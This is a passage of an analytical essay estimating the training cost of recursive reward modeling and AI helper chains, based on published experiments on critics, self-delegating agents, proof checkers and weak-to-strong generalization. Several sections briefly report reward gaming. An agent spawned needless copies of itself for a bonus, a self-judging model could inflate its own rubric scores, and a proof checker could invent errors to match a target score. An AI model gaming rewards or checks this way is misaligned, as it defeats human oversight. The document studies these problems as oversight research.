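A year earlier, in *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano had offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. The largest award went to Wei Dai for points about how hard it is to learn corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction) in small pieces. Another went to an argument that protecting the system against malicious inputs is harder than it seems. Christiano doesn't mention training cost in his descriptions of the winning entries. This is only weak evidence that cost is a minor problem, because he had asked for fatal flaws and a method can be expensive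 without being doomed.

The discussion under *Prize for probable problems* contains two arguments about depth. In one, a commenter argued that amplification can at best be aligned, if it breaks tasks into small enough pieces, or as capable as the best systems, if it doesn't, but not both. For a chain of helpers, smaller pieces would mean more roles or more levels, so the safest design could also have the fastest-growing cost. Christiano answered that he was trying to compete with particular AI techniques, and did not claim to match everything larger pieces might make possible.

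The other argument, about search, is the closest to a claim that the overhead is exponential. Suppose a system has to find a string of zeros and ones that meets some condition. There are 1,024 strings of length 10 and 2,048 of length 11, so each added digit doubles the work of an exhaustive search. One commenter suggested that a model could learn shortcuts on short strings and then use them to search longer ones, much as AlphaZero builds on its earlier searches.

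The objection was that shortcuts may not carry over. Suppose the model has learned a trick for guessing the first digit of a string of length 10. For length 11, it splits the problem between two copies of itself, one for strings that begin with 0 and one for strings that begin with 1. The trick no longer helps, because each copy already has its first digit. Each copy has to search 1,024 strings, so the total work doubles.

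The proposed fix was to train the model to estimate how likely each half is to contain a solution, and to search the more likely half first. That reduces the average amount of searching but not the worst case, and the commenter who defended it wasn't sure it fully solved the problem. The same difficulty could arise with helpers. Training a model to spot plot holes in short stories saves the developer little work if the model has to be retrained for novels, and again for a series of novels.

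## Whether one model can serve as the helper at every level

Suppose a developer needs a critic of novels, a summarizer of plots and a summarizer of chapters. All three have to read English, follow a story and write clearly. Language models acquire these abilities in pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. A developer who builds each helper from scratch has to pay for pretraining three times, instead of once for a single model that can fill all three roles.

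Besides shared parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), Leike and colleagues allow for copies of a single agent that play different sides in an adversarial game. With copies, the same model writes a plan and searches it for weaknesses.

Hubinger notes that the method permits a different model for each agent, but he bases his analysis on a single model. People judge that model's latest outputs with help from an earlier version. He therefore ties the method's competitiveness to the model's generality, since its skills might have to range from writing a novel to noticing what a chapter summary leaves out. If reward modeling can produce such a model efficiently, each extra role requires only the training specific to it. Otherwise, the developer has to use separate helpers or train a larger model.

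Self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, gives some reason to think one model could serve as the helper at every level. Discussing debate, Hubinger cites the success of self-play in Go and in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft, but adds that a human judge makes training data much scarcer than in a game. However, both sides in a debate have the same job, arguing, whereas the jobs in recursive reward modeling differ, and a model could be good at writing plans and bad at criticizing them.

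### Early experiments

One model can help itself through several levels of difficulty, at least on toy problems. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) reports training models by iterated amplification on five such problems. In one, the model sees a rule that moves each of 64 items to a new position, and must work out where an item ends up after up to 63 moves. In the others, it evaluates a variable in a list of 64 definitions, adds up a function over every input that fits a pattern, finds the distance between two points in a network, or finds the root of the tree that contains a given point.

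To find where 32 moves lead, the procedure uses the model to find where the first 16 lead, and then where the other 16 lead from there. The model trains on the combined answer, even though nobody has checked whether it is right. Early in training its answers are random, but questions about two or three moves need no help from the model, so it learns those first. It can then help with questions about four to seven moves, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63. One model therefore learns all five levels of difficulty.

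The researchers also trained models directly on correct answers for comparison. Amplification needed modestly more training steps and about twice the computation per question. Producing one training answer took several runs of the model, and the researchers used each answer about ten times, so producing the answers took about as much computation as learning from them. The overhead was therefore somewhat more than 100 percent, far above the 10 percent that Christiano later named as a goal. But that overhead covered the whole recursion. Each training answer required only one round of splitting, whether the question was about 4 moves or 63, so greater depth didn't multiply the work per question.

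Sharing a model also avoided repeated reading. Most of the work in answering a question about a large body of information is processing the information, so Christiano and colleagues had the model process it once and then answer many questions about it, which made training about ten times faster. In the novel example, a shared helper could read the manuscript once and then report on its plot, characters and prose, whereas separate helpers would each have to read it.

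However, these problems are an easy test of sharing one model across levels. Within each problem, the harder questions were mostly larger versions of the easier ones. A hand-written program replaced the human and decided how to split the questions, and the model learned from example answers instead of a reward. Even so, Christiano and colleagues needed a second model, trained to imitate how the program split questions and combined answers, to avoid running the program for every question. They had to keep updating this second model because the answers it received kept changing. It learned from 6,000 to 24,000 examples per problem, compared with tens of millions for direct training, but they expected realistic tasks to need many more.

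They also note that the mix of training questions determines how much of the model's capacity goes to each task. If a shared model has to become a good critic, it may have less capacity left for writing novels and so write them less well.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained one model to do two different jobs. It summarized some aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and wrote critiques describing a summary's flaws. One of their reasons, unrelated to cost, was that if the same model does both jobs, the critic should be able to recognize any mistake that the summarizer can.

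People then looked for flaws in summaries of texts they had not seen before, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques. With the critiques, they found about 50 percent more flaws in about the same time. Some summaries contained a flaw that their human writers had hidden on purpose, which people found 45 percent of the time with critiques and 27 percent without. The critiques don't seem to have made people much more gullible, since the writers of these misleading summaries judged 71 percent of the flaws reported with critiques to be valid, compared with 73 percent of those reported without.

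The experiments also gave some support for using one model at every level. Larger models wrote better critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. The critic also handled texts almost twice as long as any it had trained on. This is mild evidence that a developer would not have to retrain a critic each time the works get longer, although the longest of these texts was only a few thousand words.

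Even with shared parameters, the model did not produce a useful critique of every flaw it could detect. Saunders and colleagues compared how well a model could tell whether a summary had flaws with how well it could explain them, and found no clear sign that the gap closed as models grew. A shared model may therefore have the knowledge a helper needs but still need training to put it into words a person can use.

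Training that single model required human examples for every role. It learned to write summaries and critiques, tell whether a summary had flaws, judge whether a critique was helpful, and revise a summary with or without a critique. People provided examples for these six tasks in rounds, because they could criticize the model's summaries only after it had learned to write some.

### A separate critic for code

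OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, had its own parameters. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained it to review code, in the project for which contractors inserted bugs into ChatGPT's answers (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). CriticGPT and the version of ChatGPT in the study started from the same checkpoint, a saved state of a model from which training can continue, so they shared the cost of pretraining and only their later training was separate.

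The contractors checked that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked their own description of the bug against three model-written critiques. Collecting this data took several months, during which the researchers twice updated the critic that the contractors were trying to fool. The researchers also trained CriticGPT's reward model on as much of ChatGPT's comparison data as the compute budget allowed, so a developer can reuse some human judgements collected for one role when training a model for another.

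On code with errors that ChatGPT had made on its own, contractors preferred critiques by models to critiques by paid human reviewers in 63 percent of cases. A comparison with ordinary ChatGPT models is more informative about the cost of helpers. These models could also find inserted bugs, and larger ones found more. But McAleese and colleagues estimate, using what they call naive extrapolation, that an ordinary model would need around 30 times as much pretraining compute to match CriticGPT at finding these bugs without the special data. CriticGPT's fine-tuning took less compute than ChatGPT's. A general model is thus a poor substitute for a trained helper, but training the helper takes little compute compared with making the general model good enough.

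The quality of the human data also mattered. Critics trained only on rankings of critiques of code without inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests. This is probably because contractors agreed less often about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for.

CriticGPT's training partly carried over to subjects other than code. The researchers ran it on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which weren't about code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, people who saw the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24 percent of cases. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6 percent of the time. The comparison is biased in CriticGPT's favor, since the 24 percent covers only answers it had flagged. Still, the result suggests that a developer doesn't need a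 new critic for every subject.

McAleese and colleagues trained only one helper, CriticGPT, and describe critique as the first step of recursive reward modeling. They don't know when a further step would be appropriate, or whether critique can work for this purpose at all. They also didn't train a new coding model on judgements that people made with CriticGPT's help, because it would have been expensive, so they did not measure what the helper would have saved or added at the level above.

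CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code and could not look at other files, while current coding agents work on entire projects. Its success rates are therefore a poor guide to what a helper could do in 2026, but helpers may still need separate data for each role.

### Agents that delegate to copies of themselves

In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained a single language model at several levels at once. They gave it a function that launches a copy of the model on part of its task. That copy can launch further copies, and all of them train one shared set of parameters. Each copy earned a reward for its own part and, in one of the three main experiments, a bonus based on the share of its helpers that succeeded.

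One set of tasks, TextCraft-Synth, requires the agent to craft an item from parts that it must first craft from other parts. The researchers trained on recipes four to six stages deep and tested on recipes seven to nine stages deep. On these harder recipes, an agent working alone succeeded 20 percent of the time, and an agent that could delegate succeeded 88 percent. Copies could delegate at most six levels deep in training but went as deep as ten in testing. This is the best evidence so far for a constant overhead, because the extra levels required no more training.

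The agent that could delegate also learned more in the same number of training steps. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this partly to the subtasks, which give the model easier problems to practice on. When all levels share one model, practice at the lower levels can therefore improve the top agent, which offsets part of the compute spent on the helpers. Each training step takes more compute when copies of the model take part, however, so counting steps overstates the saving.

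Running the copies still takes compute, even when they share their training. The table compares agents with and without delegation on the harder crafting tasks, on questions about long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games (Oolong-Real), and on web research (DeepDive). Steps and times are averages over tasks on which both agents had some success.

| Task | Success or score: alone / with copies | Steps: alone / with copies | Time: alone / with copies |
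|---|---|---|---|
| Harder crafting | 20% / 88% | 252 / 694 | 180 s / 73 s |
| Long transcripts | 0.20 / 0.32 | 7 / 62 | 13 s / 175 s |
| Web research | 24% / 40% | 5 / 121 | 13 s / 233 s |

Delegation always took more steps, and it saved time only on the crafting tasks, where many copies could work in parallel. Each copy is also as large as the top agent. If running copies as helpers adds 10 percent to the cost of the episodes, small, specialized helpers that cost a tenth as much to run would add 1 percent.

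An agent that can easily create copies of itself can create too many. In one test, Gandhi and colleagues based the bonus on the number of successful helpers instead of their success rate. The agent learned to launch more and more copies for easy, unnecessary subtasks. Training steps became slower, and after 40 steps the agent's success on its actual task fell sharply.

Even with shared parameters, the copies learned better from separate rewards. In a shorter training run on the crafting tasks, success reached 89 percent when each copy was rewarded for its own subtask, and 79 percent when every copy was rewarded for the whole task. The researchers also gave each level equal weight, because the many copies at the lower levels could otherwise dominate what the model learned. Without equal weighting, success was 75 percent instead of 89.

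These results may not carry over to helpers that judge. Gandhi and colleagues point out that their subtasks mostly resemble smaller versions of the original task, such as crafting one part of an item, while real work often involves delegating a different kind of problem, such as checking or debugging. Judging a novel is likewise a different kind of problem from writing one. Gandhi and colleagues also trained a separate model for each of the three sets of tasks, so nobody knows whether one model could have learned to delegate in all of them.

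### Judging needs its own training

The method in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* comes closer to recursive reward modeling, because a single model with 4 billion parameters splits tasks, solves them and judges the results. Before handing a subtask to a copy of itself, the model writes a rubric, a short list of weighted criteria for success. When the copy finishes, the model scores the result against the rubric, and the copy receives that score as its reward.

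Of every 20 updates to the model, 16 train it to solve tasks, two train it to split them, and two train it to write rubrics. The researchers added these parts one at a time, on the crafting tasks and on cooking tasks in which several agents share a kitchen. The table shows average success rates.

| What the model trains on | Crafting | Cooking |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail from an outside judge, as in Gandhi and colleagues | 68.9% | 51.9% |
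| Scores from its own rubrics, without training in writing them | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| The same, with training in writing rubrics | 74.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, with a reward for splitting tasks well | 74.3% | 65.1% |

The model could write rubrics from the start, but on the cooking tasks they were no better than the judge's plain pass or fail until it had trained for that role. Sharing parameters therefore did not give the model good judgement without that training. Once it had learned to judge, it also became better at solving tasks, so in this case the two roles were complementary. The reward for splitting tasks made a difference only on the cooking tasks, where the subtasks depend on each other.

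A developer can't assume that adding a role to a shared model will leave its other roles unharmed. In another test, the researchers trained the model to write rubrics but kept rewarding its work with the outside judge's pass-or-fail verdict. It succeeded on 45.6 percent of the cooking tasks, compared with 51.9 percent for a model with no rubric training.

The training signal for rubrics also had to come from outside the model. The researchers collected eight attempts at the same subtask, had a program or a language-model judge mark each as a success or a failure, and rewarded rubrics that ranked the successes above the failures. They did not use the ordinary task reward, because a model that both does the work and writes the criteria could learn to inflate its scores without improving. When they added a reward for rubrics that spread the scores apart, which requires no outside judgement,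 success on the crafting tasks fell from 74.8 to 65.8 percent.

This risk weakens Saunders and colleagues' argument for using the same model as agent and critic. Such a critic can recognize whatever the agent recognizes, but both probably overlook the same things. A developer might still have to pay for a separate helper, at least as an occasional check.

The training times come close to measuring the overhead of a shared model. On identical hardware, the full method took 24 hours on the crafting tasks, less than the 28 and 29 hours taken by two methods that trained an agent to work alone. It also took 24 hours on the cooking tasks, where training an agent to work alone took about eight. The agents that worked alone were much less successful, however, so the longer training on the cooking tasks also brought better performance. The full method called the outside judge about 36,000 times on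 those tasks, compared with 148,000 when the judge scored every subtask directly.

But the figures come from one small model on two artificial sets of tasks, with delegation at most three levels deep. Both this method and that of Gandhi and colleagues train agents on tasks with known solutions or rules, with rewards provided by programs or language models rather than people. Software can mark eight attempts at every subtask cheaply, but paying experts to do it could be very expensive. The experiments also don't include a top agent whose work people would need help to check.

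### What sharing saves

To illustrate the saving, suppose pretraining costs 100 units and teaching a model one role costs 10, including the human data. This ratio is within the range of Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT. The top agent then costs 110. The table shows the added cost of a single helper, of the four helpers in a chain of depth 5, and of the 84 roles that result if every role needs four more over three levels. The last column assumes that teaching a role costs as much as pretraining, so the top agent costs 200.

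| Helper roles | Separate pretraining for each | Shared pretraining | Shared pretraining, expensive roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 9% | 50% |
| 4 | 400% | 36% | 200% |
| 84 | 8,400% | 764% | 4,200% |

Sharing one model reduces the overhead by a factor of eleven if each role needs little training, but only by half if each needs as much as pretraining. In both cases the overhead grows in proportion to the number of roles. It would stop growing only if later roles needed almost no training of their own. The crafting agents come close to this, since they delegated to depths they had never trained at, but their helpers all did the same kind of work.

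Sharing can also cost more than training a separate helper. In this example, a shared helper adds 9 percent to the cost of the top agent. If a much smaller model can do the job for 5 percent, including its own pretraining, the developer should train the smaller model, which would also be cheaper to run. Sharing saves the most when a helper has to be nearly as capable as the agent it judges, because a separate helper would then cost almost as much as the agent.

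A developer can count on sharing pretraining across helpers and, if one model fills several roles, the processing of long documents. It still has to pay to run the copies and to provide a training signal for each new kind of role. In recursive reward modeling, that signal consists of human judgements. Researchers could reuse some judgements from ChatGPT to train CriticGPT's reward model, but they still spent months collecting more.

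## How much new human feedback each level needs

OpenAI's contractors spent months on the data for CriticGPT, one helper at one level. If every level needs that much new human feedback, collected for that level alone, this part of the overhead grows in proportion to the number of levels, even when all levels share a model. Leike and colleagues expect a better outcome, because people do a smaller share of the evaluation as the chain gets deeper and their feedback can become coarser or more abstract.

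Their comparison with a company, though, suggests that every level needs human feedback. In the company, the user "plugs into every part of the hierarchy", teaching employees to do their jobs, teaching managers to evaluate them, and instructing the chief executive. Each new kind of helper creates similar work. If a historical novelist needs a helper that checks period details, somebody has to judge many of those checks before the developer can train it.

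A person's share of the evaluation can fall even as each judgement takes them longer. Suppose a person can judge a short story in two minutes without help. A long report would take them ten hours alone, but takes 30 minutes with helpers. Their share of the evaluation falls from 100 percent for the story to 5 percent for the report, but judging the report takes them 15 times as long.

Leike and colleagues leave open whether a developer could afford enough judgements. They think it depends mainly on how well models generalize, since a model that generalizes well needs fewer examples. An agent that already understands concepts like fairness and cooperation might also need much less feedback than one that has to learn them from scratch.

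### Number, minutes and expertise

The cost of human feedback at a level is the number of judgements, times the time each one takes, times the judge's pay rate, which depends on the expertise required. In this invented example, the number of judgements falls at every level, while the time per judgement and the pay rate rise.

| Level | Judgements | Minutes each | Total hours | Pay per hour | Cost |
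|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2 | 333 | $20 | $6,700 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 10 | 833 | $50 | $42,000 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 30 | 1,000 | $150 | $150,000 |

Level 3 needs 80 percent fewer judgements than level 1, but takes three times as many hours and costs more than 20 times as much. A developer who tracked only the number of judgements would think feedback was getting cheaper.

Helpers are supposed to reduce the time and expertise each judgement takes, and good generalization reduces the number of judgements needed. But a developer can't always cut one of these without raising another. For example, hurried judges make more mistakes, so the developer needs more judgements. To get the same amount of information, a developer needs about four times as many judgements from a judge who picks the better of two outputs 60 percent of the time as from one who is right 70 percent of the time.

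### Summaries of whole books

OpenAI tried a chain with several levels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), training GPT-3 models to summarize entire books. The books were mostly novels and averaged more than 100,000 words. A fixed program splits each book into passages. The model summarizes each passage, then summarizes groups of those summaries, and continues until one summary is left. The result is a tree, usually with four layers. The number of summaries in the third layer is an estimate based on the group sizes.

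| Height in the tree | What the model summarizes | Summaries per book | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A passage of about 600 tokens | About 200 | 128 tokens |
| 1 | 10 to 13 passage summaries | About 20 | 192 tokens |
| 2 | Up to 8 summaries from height 1 | About 3 | 384 tokens |
| 3 | The summaries from height 2 | 1 | 384 tokens |

Wu and colleagues consider this a form of recursive reward modeling if the lower summaries are meant to help people judge the higher ones. Contractors first wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's summaries to train a reward model. The researchers trained a single model to write summaries at every height. They had started with separate models for heights 0 and 1, but one model for both worked better.

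The contractors produced about 100,000 examples and comparisons in total, but the text gives no count for each height. The researchers began with the first 10 to 13 passages of each book, because they didn't want contractors to spend time on higher summaries while the model still wrote poor lower ones. Once the passage summaries looked reasonable, they added the first summary at height 1. In the last phase they collected judgements from the whole tree, picking a height at random and then a task at that height, so each height received roughly equal attention even though a book has about 200 tasks at the bottom and one at the top.

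The upper levels may not have needed judgements of their own. Models trained only on the opening passages (height 0) and the first summary above them (height 1) summarised whole books about as well as models trained on the full tree, even though nobody had judged their summaries at heights 2 and 3. More training at height 0 also tended to improve ratings at height 1. This is good evidence for the expectation that people's part in the work shrinks, since two further levels needed no new feedback.

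One reason for caution is that training on the full tree went badly, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The last large model they trained this way was noticeably worse than the one before it, and they could not rule out a bug. A better run might have shown that judgements at the top of the tree are worth collecting. Another reason is that the tasks in the tree are almost identical, because each one turns a text into a shorter text. A summarizer that works well at height 3 doesn't show that a summarizer could learn to check a novel for plagiarism without new judgements.

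Without the tree, a contractor needed more than 12 hours to read a book and more than an hour to summarize it, over 50 times as long as a single task in the tree. Contractors needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, 4 minutes to write a summary, and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. They usually compared three summaries of the same passage with each other, which reduced the average to 1.8 minutes per comparison, including reading. Across all heights, a set of three comparisons generally took 10 to 15 minutes.

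Wu and colleagues calculate that the time spent on all 100,000 judgements would have been enough for summaries of at most 2,000 books. At 13 hours per book, that is at most 26,000 hours, or about 13 people working full-time for a year. The factor of 50 probably overstates the saving, since someone who has read a novel could judge many summaries of it. The researchers thought that reusing readers in this way could save a lot of time if done well, but contractors found it difficult to write several distinct summaries of the same book.

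Part of the saving also came from having contractors judge each summary only against the text the model had received, which is easier than judging it against the book. At height 1 and above, that text consisted of other summaries, so contractors could not tell whether one of those summaries had misrepresented the book. Wu and colleagues would have preferred contractors to judge against the book itself, with the lower summaries as help. They did not do this because their models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time and the contractors' task would have become harder. Under this stricter standard, each judgement would probably take longer than the 2021 figures suggest.

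A developer also has to choose between examples and comparisons. In a test on passages with a smaller model, 5,000 examples plus 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as 10,000 examples. With twice as much data, the mixture was clearly better. At the measured speeds, 10,000 examples and 10,000 comparisons take about 1,400 hours, whereas 20,000 examples take about 2,200. But comparisons became far more efficient only after the model had learned from 10,000 or more examples. If other tasks are similar, the developer has to start each new kind of work with examples and can switch to comparisons, which are faster, later.

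For each of the 40 most popular books of 2020, two contractors read the book and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. The best model earned a 6 on just over 5 percent of its summaries and a 5 on just over 15 percent. Human summaries sometimes received these scores too, but they were much better on average. The feedback was enough to train a working chain, but not one that could replace a careful reader. The model's summaries often read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

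OpenAI's later experiments used helpers that wrote critiques, of summaries in 2022 and of code in 2024, each with one level of helpers. Language models can now read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need the tree to summarize it, but the people judging the summary still need the tree because reading the novel takes them as long as before.

### A checker for proofs, and a checker for the checker

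Judging a mathematical proof takes an expert, whereas almost any fluent reader can compare two summaries of a page. The Chinese company DeepSeek has tried to get more training out of each expert judgement. Developers often train models for mathematics with an outcome-based reward, which a program computes by comparing the final answer with the known one. That doesn't work for proofs, because the argument itself has to be right and there may be no final number. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to grade proofs, and then a second model to grade the first one's grading.

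The first model, the proof checker, reads a proof, describes any issues, and scores it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. The researchers had a language model write proofs for 17,503 problems from mathematics competitions. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs. During training, the checker earned more reward the closer its score was to the expert's.

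A checker could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if it invented the errors it described. The experts therefore also had to grade the checker's written analyses. The researchers used these grades to train the second model, which judges whether the problems in an analysis are real and justify the checker's score. They then made its verdict part of the checker's reward.

The second model's average rating of the checker's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the checker's scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before. But the checker had just been trained to earn high ratings from that same model, so some of the increase may come from learning what that model rates highly.

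So far, this supports the less hopeful expectation about feedback. The new kind of output, written analyses, required its own batch of expert grades, even though a single model later learned to do both kinds of checking. Shao and colleagues don't report how many grades the experts gave for either task or how long the grading lasted, so it's unclear whether the second batch took less effort than the first. They do consider the second task easier, because confirming a problem that someone has pointed out takes less work than finding it, and they found that models can learn it from less data.

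The researchers next trained a model to write proofs, with the checker's scores as its reward. As this model improved, it made subtler errors that the checker could miss, so the checker needed new training data. The time experts needed per judgement also rose within this single level, even though the task stayed the same, because harder problems and subtler errors take longer to grade.

At first, the researchers ran the checker several times on each proof and gave the experts a list of possible problems to review. This is very close to recursive reward modeling, with people judging a proof with a helper's critique in front of them. Then they automated the review as well:

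1. The checker analyzes the same proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a problem, the researchers have a model check several times whether the problem is real, and accept the analysis if most of these checks confirm it.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score pass, the proof receives that score.
4. If no reported problem holds up, the proof receives full marks.
5. If neither condition applies, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

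This procedure replaced human grading entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figures.

The procedure replaces experts' time with compute. With 16 analyses per proof, eight of which report problems and need eight checks each, one label takes 80 model runs. That is probably much cheaper than an hour of an expert's time, and the price of running a model is falling, unlike the price of hiring an expert.

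Experts who graded the system's best proofs found that it had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human scored 90. Switching to automatic labels evidently didn't ruin the training, although the researchers report no comparison with a version that kept using human grades.

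Once experts have taught a model to judge a kind of work, a developer could thus run later rounds of that work without new human feedback. The later rounds had harder proofs but no new kind of helper, so the result doesn't show that a helper could be trained for a new role without new feedback. Proofs also suit this approach unusually well, since experts can usually agree on whether a reported gap is real. And if the researchers discarded every proof that the checks couldn't settle, the hardest cases never became training data.

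### Research papers, at the edge of human judgement

Helpers are most useful where people can barely judge the work themselves, and there each judgement can be very expensive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, and additional computing time for experiments to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

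David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed a paper on controlling the "personas" that language models adopt. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed one on detecting when a model that predicts from tables of data becomes unreliable. The papers received 2 and 1 points out of 6, both clear rejections. The reviewers rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5.

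These reviewers had worked on the same questions for months, and very few people have that expertise in any one question. Kirgis and colleagues report that such reviews take days, which is one reason they studied only two papers, but they don't give the hours. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Either could have biased them, though the flaws they describe are serious.

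If a review takes two days and an expert's day costs $1,000, the review costs $2,000. Each agent used less than half of its $3,000 budget for model usage, so judging the paper would cost more than running the model that wrote it, not counting the computers for the experiments. Longer episodes didn't make human feedback relatively cheap here, because judging took longer too.

A conference review takes less time, but it is also less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues point out that NeurIPS would have rejected about half of the papers it accepted if it had repeated the review process. They also doubt that a reviewer with a few hours can establish whether a result is correct, new and useful. Leike's figure of 12 hours for four NeurIPS reviews therefore understates the time needed to judge research well enough to train an agent on those judgments.

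An AI reviewer is an obvious candidate for the helper. The agents could have a separate copy of the model review their drafts, and its reviews listed many of the flaws that the experts later criticized. For example, both its reviews and the experts' criticized the persona paper because the agent had hand-picked the personality traits it studied. The copy never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of review. An expert who started from its list of problems might well finish reviewing sooner.

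But the AI reviews listed the most damaging flaws among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as similarly important. The reviews were also too lenient, mostly recommending a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. One of the outside reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts. An expert would still have to weigh the problems, which may be the part that requires months of experience.

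Both of these papers were bad, so we can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognize good research or would reject any paper. To train or test such a helper, a developer needs expert verdicts on good papers as well as bad ones. At $2,000 each, 300 verdicts would cost $600,000, or 0.6 percent of the training cost of a $100 million top agent. If the helper needed 50,000 comparisons, as InstructGPT did, and each required two expert reviews at the same price, the reviews would cost $200 million, twice as much as the top agent. DeepSeek's method could bring the cost closer to $600,000, but only if models can learn to confirm flaws in research as reliably as they confirm gaps in a proof.

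## Whether errors accumulate, and how many levels are needed

If an AI reviewer learns from too few expert verdicts, it will overlook some kinds of flaws in research papers. People who judge a research agent with the reviewer's help will then reward papers with those flaws. Leike and colleagues leave open whether a helper's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next agent's training, or whether developers can set up the training so that small mistakes shrink.

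The argument that the whole chain of agents would be aligned resembles a proof by induction. People can judge the first agent unaided, and every later agent learns from judgements made with the help of an aligned one. This works only if errors stay within some bound. If errors grow from level to level, training may also cost more, because a developer can compensate by making every helper more accurate, which takes more data.

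### The price of an inherited mistake

Leike and colleagues give no error rates, so the ones in this calculation are invented. Suppose each level adds an error e of its own and multiplies the error it inherits by a:

error at level k = a × (error at level k−1) + e

After five levels the total error is e × (1 + a + a² + a³ + a⁴), which is about 1.9e if each level halves the error it inherits, 5e if it passes the error on unchanged, and 31e if it doubles it.

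Suppose the developer wants a total error of 1 percent. If errors pass on unchanged, each of the five levels may add only 0.2 percent. If the data a level needs grows as 1/error, each level needs five times as much data as a single level with an error of 1 percent, and the whole chain needs 25 times as much. Data needs could also grow as 1/error², as they do for a pollster, who needs four times as many respondents to halve the margin of error. In that case each level needs 25 times as much data, and the chain needs 125 times as much.

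| What each level does to inherited error | Error each of five levels may add | Total data, if needs grow as 1/error | Total data, if needs grow as 1/error² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves it | 0.52% | 10 times | 19 times |
| Passes it on unchanged | 0.20% | 25 times | 125 times |
| Doubles it | 0.03% | 155 times | 4,805 times |

A chain of five levels would need five times the data of a single level even if errors never passed from one level to the next. If each level adds an error of e and halves the error it inherits, the accumulated error stays below 2e. Each level then needs at most two or four times as much data as it would alone, depending on whether error is inversely proportional to the amount of data or to its square root, and the total data grows in proportion to depth. If errors pass on unchanged, the total data grows with the square or the cube of the depth. It grows exponentially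 only if levels magnify the errors they inherit.

At $5 each, 50,000 comparisons cost $250,000, or 0.25 percent of the training cost of a $100 million top agent. Multiplying that cost by 25 gives about 6 percent, and multiplying it by 125 gives about 31 percent. With doubling errors and the less favorable data needs, the comparisons would cost $1.2 billion. A developer could save a little by spending more on the lowest levels, whose errors double most often, but even the best split only reduces the 155 in the table to about 126.

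Whether a is above or below 1 probably depends on the kind of mistake. When a critic invents a plot hole, the person can look up the passage and dismiss the complaint, so the mistake wastes time but doesn't affect the evaluation. When the critic misses a real plot hole, the person has no complaint to check. The novelist then earns full reward despite the plot hole and may learn to produce more of the same kind, so the critic's mistake could become common even if it was rare at first.

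Leike and colleagues suggest dampening mistakes with ensembles, which are groups of agents that do the same job, or with agents that learn to find and counteract mistakes. If three helpers each err 10 percent of the time, independently, their majority errs only 2.8 percent of the time. But if each helper costs 5 percent as much to train as the agent above it, using three helpers per agent instead of one raises the ceiling on the total cost of training helpers from about 5 to about 18 percent of the top agent's training cost. That would be a good trade if the errors were independent, but three copies of one model probably overlook many of the same things.

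### Models that learn from weaker models

Some evidence about a comes from experiments in which a strong student model learns from a weaker teacher model's answers instead of correct ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) did this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* with language tasks, chess puzzles, and reward modeling on ChatGPT's comparison data. They measured how much of the performance gap the student closed between its teacher and a strong model trained on correct answers.

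This measure gives the value of a. Suppose the teacher gets 30 percent of questions wrong, and the strong model would get 10 percent wrong after training on correct answers. A student that closes a quarter of this 20-point gap gets 25 percent wrong. Three quarters of the teacher's extra errors have passed to the student, so a is 0.75.

On the language tasks, the largest student of the smallest teacher typically closed about 25 percent of the gap. Training that reinforced the student's confidence in its own answers, even where it disagreed with the teacher, raised the figure to nearly 80 percent, which would put a at about 0.2. Results were worse on reward modeling, the task closest to a chain of helpers. Students closed only about 30 to 40 percent of the gap, even when the researchers added a round of fine-tuning and stopped training at the best moment. A developer couldn't stop at that moment,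 because finding it requires the correct answers.

The students copied some of their teachers' mistakes, agreeing with the teacher more often than the teacher was right. Larger students copied fewer mistakes. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student trained only to match the teacher should imitate it perfectly. A developer therefore can't reduce inherited errors by having a flawed helper label more examples. The extra data in the table above would have to come from people or from a better helper.

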